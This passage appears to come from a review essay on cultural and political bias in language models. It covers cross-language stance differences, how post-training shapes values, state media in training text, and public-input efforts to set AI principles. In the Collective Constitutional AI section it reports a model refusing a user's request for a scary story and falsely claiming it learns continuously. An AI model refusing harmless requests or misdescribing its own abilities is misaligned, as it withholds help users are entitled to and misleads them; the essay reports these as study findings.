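A one-sided default could matter most when people ask for advice about their own lives. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users in ten countries. In one, a newly married woman's husband wants her to give up her career. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home. Some prompts were in English and others in the local language, and some named the user's country. Two other AI models scored each of the 840 responses from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted from each response's score a score for the country's own values, taken from the World Values Survey.

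On average the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only exception, with advice 0.43 points more collectivist than its survey score. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the models having learned an old stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded, while present-day Japanese respondents are fairly secular and individualist.

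The survey scores seem to be wrong. The audit uses question 45 to measure attitudes to divorce and question 75 to measure attitudes to gender roles. But the International Household Survey Network, which catalogues survey data, lists question 45 as being about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing (*World Values Survey*, 2024) and question 75 as being about confidence in universities (*World Values Survey*, 2023). The audit's largest gaps, on women's careers and arranged marriage, depend on these two questions.

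Removing the three marriage and gender dilemmas makes the exception for Japan slightly stronger, so it does not depend on them. But the audit gives Japan the maximum score of 5.00 on religion. By its stated method, that would require every Japanese respondent to have chosen the most extreme answer. So the figures for the gap between advice and local values, including Japan's, are not reliable.

The scores for the advice itself do not depend on the survey. Advice averaged 4.23 for English prompts that named no country. It scored about 3, which counts as balanced, for users who said they were from India, and between 3.5 and 3.6 for those who said they were from Japan. The models therefore adapted to the user's country, though the AI judges also knew the country, which may have influenced their scores.

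Even if the survey scores are correct, the national average might be the wrong standard for judging a model's advice. The woman in the career dilemma says she does not want to give up her career. Advice that takes her side is individualist, but it also responds to what she said she wanted, and many people who ask for advice disagree with the majority around them. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the audit measures how models behave, not what users in those countries want. A gap between the advice and public opinion is a failure of representation, but it does not show that the people who receive the advice reject it, or should.

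### How post-training can override coverage

If models have learned many views and still favour some of them, post-training may be the cause. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* by controlling exactly which opinions a model saw at that stage. Their groups were Americans divided by party, education or religion, not by language, but the experiment applies to any two groups that disagree.

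The researchers began with survey questions on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers, such as 200 questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. They made a training set by rewording some of the questions many times and attaching one group's majority answer to each example. They varied the share of answers that came from the first group from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each version, and then checked which group's answers each model's answers matched.

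Their agreement score is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's answer, divided by the number on which it gives either group's answer. A score of 0.5 means the model gives each group's answer equally often. Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic, and the trained model gives the Democratic answer to 90 questions and the Republican answer to 10. Its agreement score is 90 / (90 + 10), or 0.9. This is 0.2 higher than the Democratic share of the training answers, a difference the researchers call amplification.

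Every model the researchers trained amplified the larger group's view when it answered directly on topics from its training set. The amplification persisted when they compared the full probabilities of all the answers, so it didn't happen only because a model gives its most likely answer each time, which would turn a 70% preference into a unanimous one. It also persisted when they diluted the opinions with unrelated training tasks. On topics outside the training set, the models leaned the same way but less strongly, so they had learned a general tendency to side with one group.

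Letting the models reason before answering removed most of the amplification. Their agreement scores then roughly matched the mixture in the training set, so a set that was 70% Democratic still produced a model that sided with Democrats about 70% of the time.

This is a problem for Altman's "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. Even if a developer collected opinions in exactly the right proportions, a model that answered directly could give the majority more than its share. A 50:50 mixture avoids that, but it brings back the problem of giving the two language groups the same weight when they differ in size.

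Liu and colleagues also tested whether balanced training could repair a model that already leaned one way. They made eleven versions of a Llama model, ranging from one that never sided with Democrats to one that nearly always did, and retrained each one. The outcome depended on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, made all eleven versions side with both parties equally when the examples were roughly balanced.

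Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, left most of the original lean in place when the pairs were balanced. To remove a strong lean, the training set needed a clear majority of answers from the other side. When training included a third method, which rewards the model for the better answers among those it writes itself, some versions stayed unbalanced whatever the mixture. This is probably because the method cannot reward an opposing answer that the model never writes. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with human raters, who could not choose a religious answer if no model wrote one.

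An earlier study, *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), also found that supervised fine-tuning has the most influence on a model's values. The researchers saved copies of Llama and Qwen models throughout post-training and asked each copy 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. The models' positions changed early in supervised fine-tuning, and the direction depended on the training examples. Llama became much more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and more supportive after training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. The examples leaned the same way, with 72% of the relevant WildChat samples neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones supportive. Yet people mostly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views.

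Later training on two standard sets of human and AI preferences barely changed these positions. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues, who found that preference training could amplify a lean. But Bhatia and colleagues found that the better and worse answers in the standard sets usually differed in style and expressed similar values, so the sets contained little information about which values to prefer. When they built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, direct preference optimisation shifted the models' positions, though only partway when the new view conflicted with what the model had already learned.

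Both studies show that a fairly narrow set of examples can change a model's views after its original training. But both used small models, and neither varied the range of languages or cultures in the original training text, so they don't show how much that range shapes a model's views before post-training.

Those examples can pass on a model's leanings without mentioning a disputed topic. Liu and colleagues had models with known leanings answer general-knowledge, common-sense and mathematics questions, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models acquired the original models' political, educational or religious leanings in every combination the researchers tried. A developer could gather text from every culture and still import another model's values by using that model to write training examples.

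## Does one model give the same political answers in every language?

On the war in Ukraine, current models lean the same way in every language, but much more strongly in some than in others. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash ten pairs of statements about the war. One pair contrasts a Russian claim to Crimea based on historical ties with a Ukrainian claim based on internationally recognised borders. Each model rated its agreement with all 20 statements ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 scores across the three models.

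For each language, Chupilkin subtracted the models' average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from their average agreement with the pro-Russian ones. The score can range from −100 to 100, and a negative score means the models agreed more with the pro-Ukrainian statements. It was −70.49 in Ukrainian, −53.87 in Swedish, −44.97 in Russian and −42.72 in Mandarin Chinese. The score closest to zero was −27.31, in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. A Russian speaker would therefore still get answers closer to Ukraine's position than to Russia's, and the answers in Mandarin and Sango leaned less towards Ukraine than those in Russian.

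These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. Chupilkin's labels show which side a statement supports, not whether it is true, so a score of zero would not necessarily be unbiased. The models also gave ratings, and a rating of 60 instead of 80 might make little difference to the paragraph an ordinary user reads.

Chupilkin then gave each country the average score of its official languages and compared that score with the views of the country's people and government on the war.

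| Compared with | Countries | Correlation with a more Russia-leaning score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public with a favourable view of Russia | 35 | 0.569 |
| Failure to support Ukraine in six UN votes | 183 | 0.384 |
| Aid to Ukraine as a share of GDP | 41 | −0.707 |

The same broad pattern appears in all three models, and it remains when any one pair of statements is removed. Countries with the same official languages get the same score regardless of how they vote, but averaging such countries together makes the correlations slightly stronger.

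A correlation cannot show where the pattern comes from. Chupilkin suggests information warfare, in which governments spread their accounts of a war in many languages and some of that text ends up in training data, but the study did not trace any text. Another possible explanation is that models perform poorly in some languages. A model that processes a statement poorly may give it a middling rating, which pulls the score towards zero and looks like sympathy for Russia. The countries at the Russia-leaning end include the Central African Republic, Mali, the Maldives and Laos, whose languages have little text online, and Chupilkin reports no check for this effect. Poor performance would not explain the gap between Ukrainian and Russian, since both languages have plenty of text online.

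Translation may account for some of the differences too, since Chupilkin used automatic translations and automatic checks. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that, across 14 languages, changing the language often moved a model's position on a political compass by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but a model told to answer as a left-wing libertarian stayed in roughly that region in all of them. The paper therefore treats these shifts as disturbances in the measurement, not as proof that models reason differently about politics for each culture.

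### From state media to a model's answers

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues examine training text. They link six studies, five about China, to argue that governments that control the press already influence models they do not regulate.

Researchers compared the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or had distributed through a political study app. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with those articles, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer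 who blocked those sites would still collect most of them.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training text, so the researchers tested whether commercial models had memorised any of it. They took 20-word phrases typical of the state articles and gave each model the first ten words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The state's text therefore probably appeared more than once in the models' training data.

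In the third study, researchers tested how such text affects a model by taking Llama 2, which had learned from very little Chinese, and training it further on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news from state-controlled outlets and ordinary web pages shifted its answers the same way, but less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it was, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. The effect was smaller in other languages, and among these it was largest in languages that share written characters with Chinese, such as Japanese.

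If commercial models learned from the same material, they should also be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages and translated the answers, so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. With an AI judge, the newer and larger models of the time showed a bigger difference, up to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

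The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the descriptions differed little or were slightly less favourable in the national language. The result held when the researchers compared the national language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

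Only the third study changed the training text, so it provides the strongest evidence about cause. It shows that state text can shift a model's answers, but not how much of the difference in a commercial model comes from state text, partly because the study trained Llama on that text last, when new material has the most influence. People who write in Chinese may also be more favourable to China for their own reasons, although censorship makes it hard to know what they would otherwise have written. Waight and colleagues accept that each study's results have other possible explanations, but argue that state influence best fits all six. Most of the models they tested date from 2023 to 2025, but they replicated the memorisation, Chinese–English and 37-country results with the newest models available when the paper came out.

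### What wider coverage brings in

The previous section treated a lack of text as the problem with poorly covered languages. Adding text creates another problem when one government produces much of it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched large public web collections for pages from state media. Such pages made up 17.8% of the Uyghur text, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. In Chinese the share was only 0.2%, because there is so much other text. (This is lower than Waight and colleagues' 1.64% at least partly because it leaves out copies on other websites.)

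Some state media are public broadcasters with editorial independence. They supplied 7.7% of the text in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and 6.8% of the Māori text. But a developer who wants more Turkmen text has few sources besides government-controlled media, so the added text will carry some of the government's view of Turkmenistan. Giving small languages more weight in training is the natural way to make coverage fairer, but it also gives that view more weight.

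Independent publishers are also blocking the programs that collect web pages. State media pages make up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English web text in each collection, but the share of those pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the latest jump to blocking by independent outlets. Newspapers have good commercial reasons to block these programs, but state outlets mostly stay free and open.

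### Who owns the Spratly Islands?

Territorial disputes make a convenient test because the claimants often speak different languages. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues, including Kashmir, Crimea, the Kuril Islands and the Aegean islands. When the two sides had different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language was used in the prompt. Changing the language shifted answers more than anything else the researchers tried, including giving the model arguments against its position.

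The effect of switching languages differs between models. In *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (2026) had six models play five countries and an auditing council in an invented maritime crisis, with ten games in English and ten in Turkish. Llama 4 became more threatening in Turkish, Gemini 3.1 Pro became much less so, and GPT-4o showed no clear change. Each model played only one role, so the role may explain part of the difference. On less heated questions, some models hardly change. In a test on Swiss popular votes, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude on 93.8%, but Mistral on only 50%.

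Researchers usually score consistency as the share of language pairs that produce the same answer. If a model assigns Crimea to Ukraine in English and Ukrainian but to Russia in Russian, one of the three pairs agrees, so the score is 33%. A model that gave the same wrong answer in all three languages would score 100%. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) points out that a model can also get 60% of questions right in each of two languages and still be inconsistent, if it gets different questions wrong in each.

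In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) scored answers about 251 disputed territories on three measures. The first is consistency, and the second, which they call factuality, is how often the English answer matches Wikipedia. The third, geopolitical bias, compares how often answers in the language of the country that controls the territory match Wikipedia with how often answers in the other claimants' languages do.

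The Spratly Islands in the South China Sea have six claimants: China, Taiwan, Vietnam, Malaysia, the Philippines and Brunei. GPT-4o, which had to choose one, chose Vietnam when asked in English, Malay, Tagalog or Vietnamese. It chose China when asked in simplified or traditional Chinese. The answers therefore agree in 7 of the 15 possible pairs, or 47%, with six pairs among the four languages that produced "Vietnam" and one between the two forms of Chinese.

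The language of the question clearly affected GPT-4o's answers, but several of them did not favor the asker's side. Speakers of Malay and Tagalog got Vietnam's claim rather than their own country's. The answer in traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan, was Beijing's government rather than Taipei's.

The answers changed again when GPT-4o could look up documents, as many chatbots now do. When it had only English Wikipedia passages, its answer in Chinese switched to Vietnam as well, although the passages were largely neutral. When it had passages in the language of the question and had to cite them, its answers switched from Vietnam to China in English and Malay, and to the Philippines in Tagalog. In another test, the system found the same neutral English passage for every language. In Vietnamese, GPT-4o used the documents to argue that Vietnam's claim was well established, while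 in Chinese it pointed to China's administration of the islands from Hainan.

Across all the territories, models answered more consistently when they looked up Wikipedia articles in several languages. The consistency of Command-R, a model built for this kind of search, rose from 64.2% to 78.7%. Looking up articles only in the language of the question raised Command-R's consistency to 74.3% but lowered GPT-4o mini's from 78.6% to 71.7%. The sources can also change which side a model favours. GPT-4o mini favoured Russia's claim to Crimea when it answered from memory and Ukraine's when it used Wikipedia.

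Li, Haider and colleagues repeated the test with state media in place of Wikipedia. When a model was given only outlets from the country whose language the question was in, its answers moved towards that country's claims. English articles for foreign readers had the strongest effect, stronger than the articles the same governments publish for their own citizens. Pooling the state media of all the claimants made the answers more consistent and less biased than using one country's outlets, but it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. Using every government's media may therefore make a model's answers more consistent without making them more accurate, at least if Wikipedia is the right standard for a disputed island. Both experiments used GPT-4o and other models that are now old.

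### A local answer or the same answer for everyone

A developer could leave the differences between languages alone, or even encourage them, so that speakers of each language get answers in their own terms. People who use only one language might be content. But Russian and Ukrainian speakers would get different answers about the same war, and if people approve of the model only because they haven't compared answers, their approval is weak evidence that it is acceptable.

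Language is also a poor indicator of which side somebody is on. Many Ukrainians speak Russian at home, and a Ukrainian who asks in Russian gets answers that favour Ukraine, but less strongly than answers in Ukrainian do. Mandarin is the main language in both Beijing and Taipei. To answer each side in its own terms, a model would need to know much more about a user than the language of the question.

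The alternative is to give everyone the same answer in substance. This is partly a technical problem, and the Swiss result suggests that developers can solve much of it. Waight and colleagues mention the crude method of having the system translate every question into one language before the model answers. The differences between languages would largely disappear, but everyone would get whatever slant the model has in that language.

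It is harder to choose the answer. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and an answer could pass only if it acknowledged the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. GPT-5.2 passed every question in both languages. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max failed every question in both. Both models are perfectly consistent, and the government in Beijing, which claims Taiwan, would presumably object to the one that got full marks. (Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models differed between the two languages, but at least four had identical results in both, so the number cannot be higher than 13.)

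None of these studies asked people in the countries involved whether they would accept a uniform answer. Legislators and foreign ministries may well be stricter than the public. Whatever the answer, some claimant states would probably reject it, but nobody has measured how many of their citizens would.

### Can the model just report who claims what?

The model could avoid choosing a side by saying in every language that Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, and that Ukraine and much of the world regard the peninsula as Ukrainian. Russian state media stresses who controls the territory, and Ukrainian state media stresses the internationally recognised border, so this answer includes the main point of each. It is also more useful than the single word "Russia" or "Ukraine".

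Models often avoid taking a side when a question doesn't force them to. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, asked five models about four East Asian disputes, including the islands that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. The models gave the most neutral or evasive answers to open questions and more often favored a side when they had to choose. Much of the evidence on territorial disputes comes from forced choices, so it probably overstates how far a model's ordinary answers contradict each other across languages. Open-ended answers can still differ by language, though, as they did in Waight and colleagues' study.

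Reporting the claims works best when the parties agree on the surrounding facts and words, but they often don't. Li, Haider and colleagues quote a Russian outlet saying that Crimea "rejoined" Russia and a Ukrainian one saying that Russia "annexed" it. A model can avoid both verbs by saying that Russia took control, but Ukrainians may find that too mild, and Russians may object that it leaves out the referendum. Choosing a place name can also mean taking a side. One of Alali and colleagues' 24 questions was whether "the Persian Gulf" is the correct name for the water between Iran and the Arabian Peninsula.

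An answer that lists each side's claims can also state contested or false claims as fact. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) quotes a model's answer about the status of Taiwan that describes Beijing's position and then Taiwan's self-government. The answer also states as fact that the United Nations and most countries recognise Beijing's claim to the island, and that no country officially recognises Taiwan as a sovereign state. But about a dozen countries have formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan under its official name, and others, including the United States, acknowledge Beijing's position without endorsing it. A Taiwanese reader would have good reason to call the answer biased, even though it includes both sides.

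Some claimants reject even-handed answers because they object to hearing the other claim at all. Ko's test automatically fails an answer that contains certain phrases, such as "One China principle" or "province of China", even if the answer attributes them to Beijing. A model could pass by describing Beijing's position in other words, but it could not use Beijing's name for it. South Korea's government maintains that there is no territorial dispute over Dokdo, so an answer that begins by calling the islands disputed already contradicts it.

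The approach helps least when the user wants a judgement rather than a list. One of Chupilkin's test statements was that Russia was justified in using force to keep Ukraine out of NATO. A model could reply that Russia's government agrees and Ukraine's disagrees, which would be accurate and identical in all 112 languages. Many Ukrainians would still see this as false balance, because it treats the invasion of their country as a matter of opinion. Answering in every language that the invasion was unjustified would be just as consistent, but supporters of the Russian government would call it biased.

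## What has asking the public about AI values achieved?

A developer that has to choose a default some users will dislike can ask the public for help. Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, was probably the first project to both gather public input and train a language model with it. It used an existing method, Constitutional AI, in which a list of written principles guides post-training. The model picks which of its answers better fits a principle, and those choices replace some of the human ratings. The project replaced Anthropic's own list with one that members of the public had written and voted on.

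For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They invited only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had also read news about it, because a pilot without this filter had attracted spam. They assumed the filter would not distort the sample much because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but reading about AI and discussing it is a much stricter test than having heard of ChatGPT.

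Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that training on principles could not fulfil, such as asking the AI to report illegal activity, leaving 275 statements.

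Polis sorted the voters into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement that 90% of each group agreed with would score 0.81, while one that everybody in one group but only 60% of the other agreed with would score 0.6. Anthropic's existing list contained 95 separate ideas, so the researchers took the 95 top-scoring statements. The resulting cutoff of 0.723 was therefore not based on a theory of how much agreement is enough. After merging similar statements, they had 75 principles.

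This aggregation rule stops a large group from outvoting a small one by dropping whatever the groups disagree about. The dropped statements include two from the researchers' own starting list, one that would have had the AI put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and one that would have had it put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Other aggregation rules would have kept different statements, but every rule has drawbacks. The surviving principles include some that hardly anyone could oppose, such as choosing the answer with "the most good qualities". The public also wanted the model to be as unbiased and objective as possible on every topic, which leaves open what "unbiased" means.

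The result also depended on which public the researchers asked. Four of the 58 principles on Anthropic's list were instructions to avoid offending people from non-Western cultures or less industrialised countries. The American list had only a general principle about accepting people of all races, religions and backgrounds, although one of the starting statements was about respecting non-Western perspectives.

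### What changed in the model

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their list of principles, one from the public and one from Anthropic. They tested both on BBQ, which measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The model with the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories, which include age, religion and nationality. The difference was larger for disability, which only the public's list mentions. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and harmless.

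The political results were less clear. Both models matched liberal opinion better than conservative opinion, and the public's principles did not change that. Those principles also made the model slightly less representative of every American political group. Its answers matched each group's opinions less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion. The participants may not have minded, since one of their principles was to prefer facts to opinion.

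Some principles had effects the voters probably did not foresee. One principle was to choose the response that is "least scary", and the model refused a user's request for a scary story. Another was to prefer responses that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model gave the misleading answer that it was continuously learning, whereas the model with Anthropic's principles correctly answered that it did not learn from new experiences. Participants had voted on abstract rules without seeing examples of how a model would apply them.

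### Judging answers instead of rules

OpenAI has tried to avoid that problem by asking people about particular answers. Through an earlier grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, it had paid ten outside teams to experiment with public input. One of those teams, made up of Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, argued in its report *Recursive Public* that any process would have to balance ethical concerns with commercial, legal and technical ones. OpenAI did this balancing itself in its own exercise, published in August 2025.

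About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Everyone had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Each person read between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot and ranked four answers to each. The requests were chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. OpenAI had a model write three of the four answers to reflect different opinions, which partly avoids the problem that people cannot choose an answer they never see.

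GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. That figure partly reflects the model's training because, as OpenAI acknowledges, it had already learned from data about human preferences. People might have agreed with its rankings fairly often even if the rules had been different.

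Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Groups are especially likely to call a model biased on topics like politics and conspiracy theories, so the 80% average is weak evidence that they would accept the same answers on those topics.

Researchers and a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted changes to the rules. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some changes, postponed others, and set the rest aside as wrong in principle or impractical. The reviewers considered risks that participants had not, such as whether looser rules would let somebody manipulate huge numbers of users. Participants had also judged answers containing erotica without having to think about children's safety. These are good reasons not to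 adopt a crowd's rankings automatically. But OpenAI did not check with the participants that the final proposals reflected what they meant, and it was least willing to change the rules with the most authority.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same exercise to find out why people preferred some answers to others. After ranking the answers to a request, each participant rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 (something to avoid) to 10 (something to do). Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, though nobody else rated those. After discarding unclear or irrelevant criteria, the researchers had about 15,000 for 986 requests.

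An answer's score depends on which criteria it meets. Each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If two criteria have the same average rating, one that 16 people rated counts only twice as much as one that a single person wrote.

To test the scores, the researchers had 982 people, including 297 newcomers from 31 countries, rank new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The scores were better at predicting the crowd's average ranking, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. The criteria therefore predict a crowd's average preferences fairly well, but any one person's preferences only weakly.

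CoVal also has a short version, which keeps at most four highly rated and compatible criteria for each request. It predicted the average ranking just as well, at 76%. But this test is poor at detecting the loss of minority views, because a minority has little effect on an average. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes both a criterion to provide Islamic context and a criterion to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The short list has neither, but it includes a criterion to mention gender equality.

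In another example, a parent wants help talking to a child "about our beliefs on being gay". Under the short list, the model should use a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions, and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent whose religion teaches otherwise would probably not call that neutral. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short list often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

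### Four countries discuss chatbots

In a deliberative poll, participants debate with each other, which they did not do in these exercises. A sample of the public answers questions, reads balanced briefings, discusses the issues in small groups and questions experts, then answers the same questions again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reused questions from one such poll about chatbots, along with the answers of its 393 American participants. Meta held the poll in October 2023 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, and it also covered Brazil, Germany and Spain.

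*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports what the forum's 1,545 participants thought of 38 proposals before and after a weekend of discussion. Several proposals concerned whose sources and perspectives a chatbot should use.

| Proposal (share in favour after deliberation) | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use globally recognised sources, such as the World Health Organization | 77% | 84% | 83% | 65% |
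| Use sources from the user's national organisations | 69% | 51% | 61% | 59% |
| Draw on national organisations' perspectives, unless they conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups | 61% | 70% | 68% | 62% |
| Draw on national organisations' perspectives, whatever their human rights record | 44% | 30% | 34% | 39% |
| Draw on international organisations' perspectives, even if they conflict with local or national ones | 62% | 63% | 55% | 55% |
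| Cite local media and national guidance, even if they contradict the chatbot maker's values | 62% | 71% | 75% | 64% |
| Draw on perspectives from the country where the chatbot was created | 77% | 51% | 48% | 58% |

Majorities in all four countries wanted chatbots to use national perspectives as long as these respected human rights. In Brazil, 54% were willing to drop that condition before deliberation and 44% afterwards. This is common ground, but people who agree on human rights in general can still disagree about whether a particular law or custom violates them.

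The countries differed most on whether a chatbot should reflect the country that made it, an idea Brazilians liked much more than Spaniards did. Majorities in all four countries supported international perspectives that conflict with local ones, and also local sources that contradict the maker's values. A chatbot could report both, but participants rated each proposal separately, so the results don't show which should come first. Each country also held its discussions separately and in its own language, so the forum shows where the four publics' views overlap, not what compromise they would accept.

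Deliberation can bring opponents closer together. Hewitt and colleagues compared four American polls, including this one, and found that the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale. They then had 4,088 Americans discuss the same topics with chatbots. People's views tended to move in the same directions as in the polls, but the gap between the parties did not narrow. A company that used its own chatbot instead of the forums would save money but might lose this benefit.

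In November 2025, Meta and companies including Microsoft and PayPal consulted 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants in both countries preferred agents tailored to their culture over standardised ones. This is evidence that many people would not choose a single shared default if they had an alternative. Participants also wanted to tell the agent about their culture themselves, rather than have it guess from their language or location. That would keep an agent from assuming, for example, that a Ukrainian who writes in Russian sides with Russia. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) has announced another forum for 2026, with more companies taking part.

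### Who takes part, and who has the last word?

People who volunteer for these exercises tend to be unusually interested in AI. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people for Meta's 2023 forum, of whom about a third were interested and 9.4% took part. It weighted the results to match each country by age, gender and education, but not by interest in AI. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, whereas Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey from earlier that year as finding that few Americans had tried ChatGPT.

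OpenAI's English requirement is a bigger problem for a model meant to serve the world. It excluded anyone who reads only Swahili or Zulu, even though models work less well in such languages. Translating the exercise would be a fairly easy fix, and Meta's forum ran in four languages.

The organisers also had a lot of influence over the questions. OpenAI chose the requests, and models wrote the answers. Meta's participants discussed a fixed agenda. Polis was more open because participants could propose their own rules, but only for how a chatbot should behave. Huang and colleagues point out that the project did not address how the company that makes the chatbot should be governed.

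A group consulted by a company cannot make it follow their conclusions, even if the members are well chosen and the questions are open. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes its 2023 forum as a complement to advice from experts and others. In an essay excerpted by The Living Library, an adviser to OpenAI's grant programme who had seen Meta's process from the inside called it a valuable proof of concept. But the adviser said participants would need more power, and the process would need to be more open, before it was truly democratic.

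*Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* objects that the public's list of principles influenced only part of the model's training. Both of Huang and colleagues' models did learn from the same human ratings of helpfulness. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new 79-page constitution for Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the company describing it as an account of "Anthropic's intentions" for the model's values and behaviour.

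*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on AI and blockchains, concludes that companies have explored democratic control of AI's values but do not seem to have adopted it in any meaningful way, and suggests that they have little incentive to give up control. That seems broadly right, though OpenAI did change some of its rules in response to public input.

A company can also influence the result without openly vetoing anything. Someone has to condense thousands of comments into a few rules, and AI increasingly does much of that work. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* warns that an AI summary could pull the public's views towards the model's own values, and that outsiders would struggle to see how the comments became rules. OpenAI concedes that a heavily automated process may not seem legitimate enough.

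Newer methods are designed to keep more of what people meant. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) builds a constitution from the reasons and values people give, and survey participants strongly preferred this constitution to one from a rival method. But models trained on the two constitutions scored about the same on standard tests, so a more popular constitution does not necessarily produce a measurably different model. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries with their own models let citizens keep revising the rules. This is still only a proposal. It would move decisions about the rules away from private companies, but a national constitution would do little for users in other countries.

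### Would outsiders accept the result?

A thousand participants are a tiny fraction of a chatbot's users, so public input can make a model widely accepted only if people who did not take part trust the result. Huang and colleagues suggest that high agreement on the principles makes it less likely that some groups will reject them. This is plausible, but they did not ask anyone outside the exercise.

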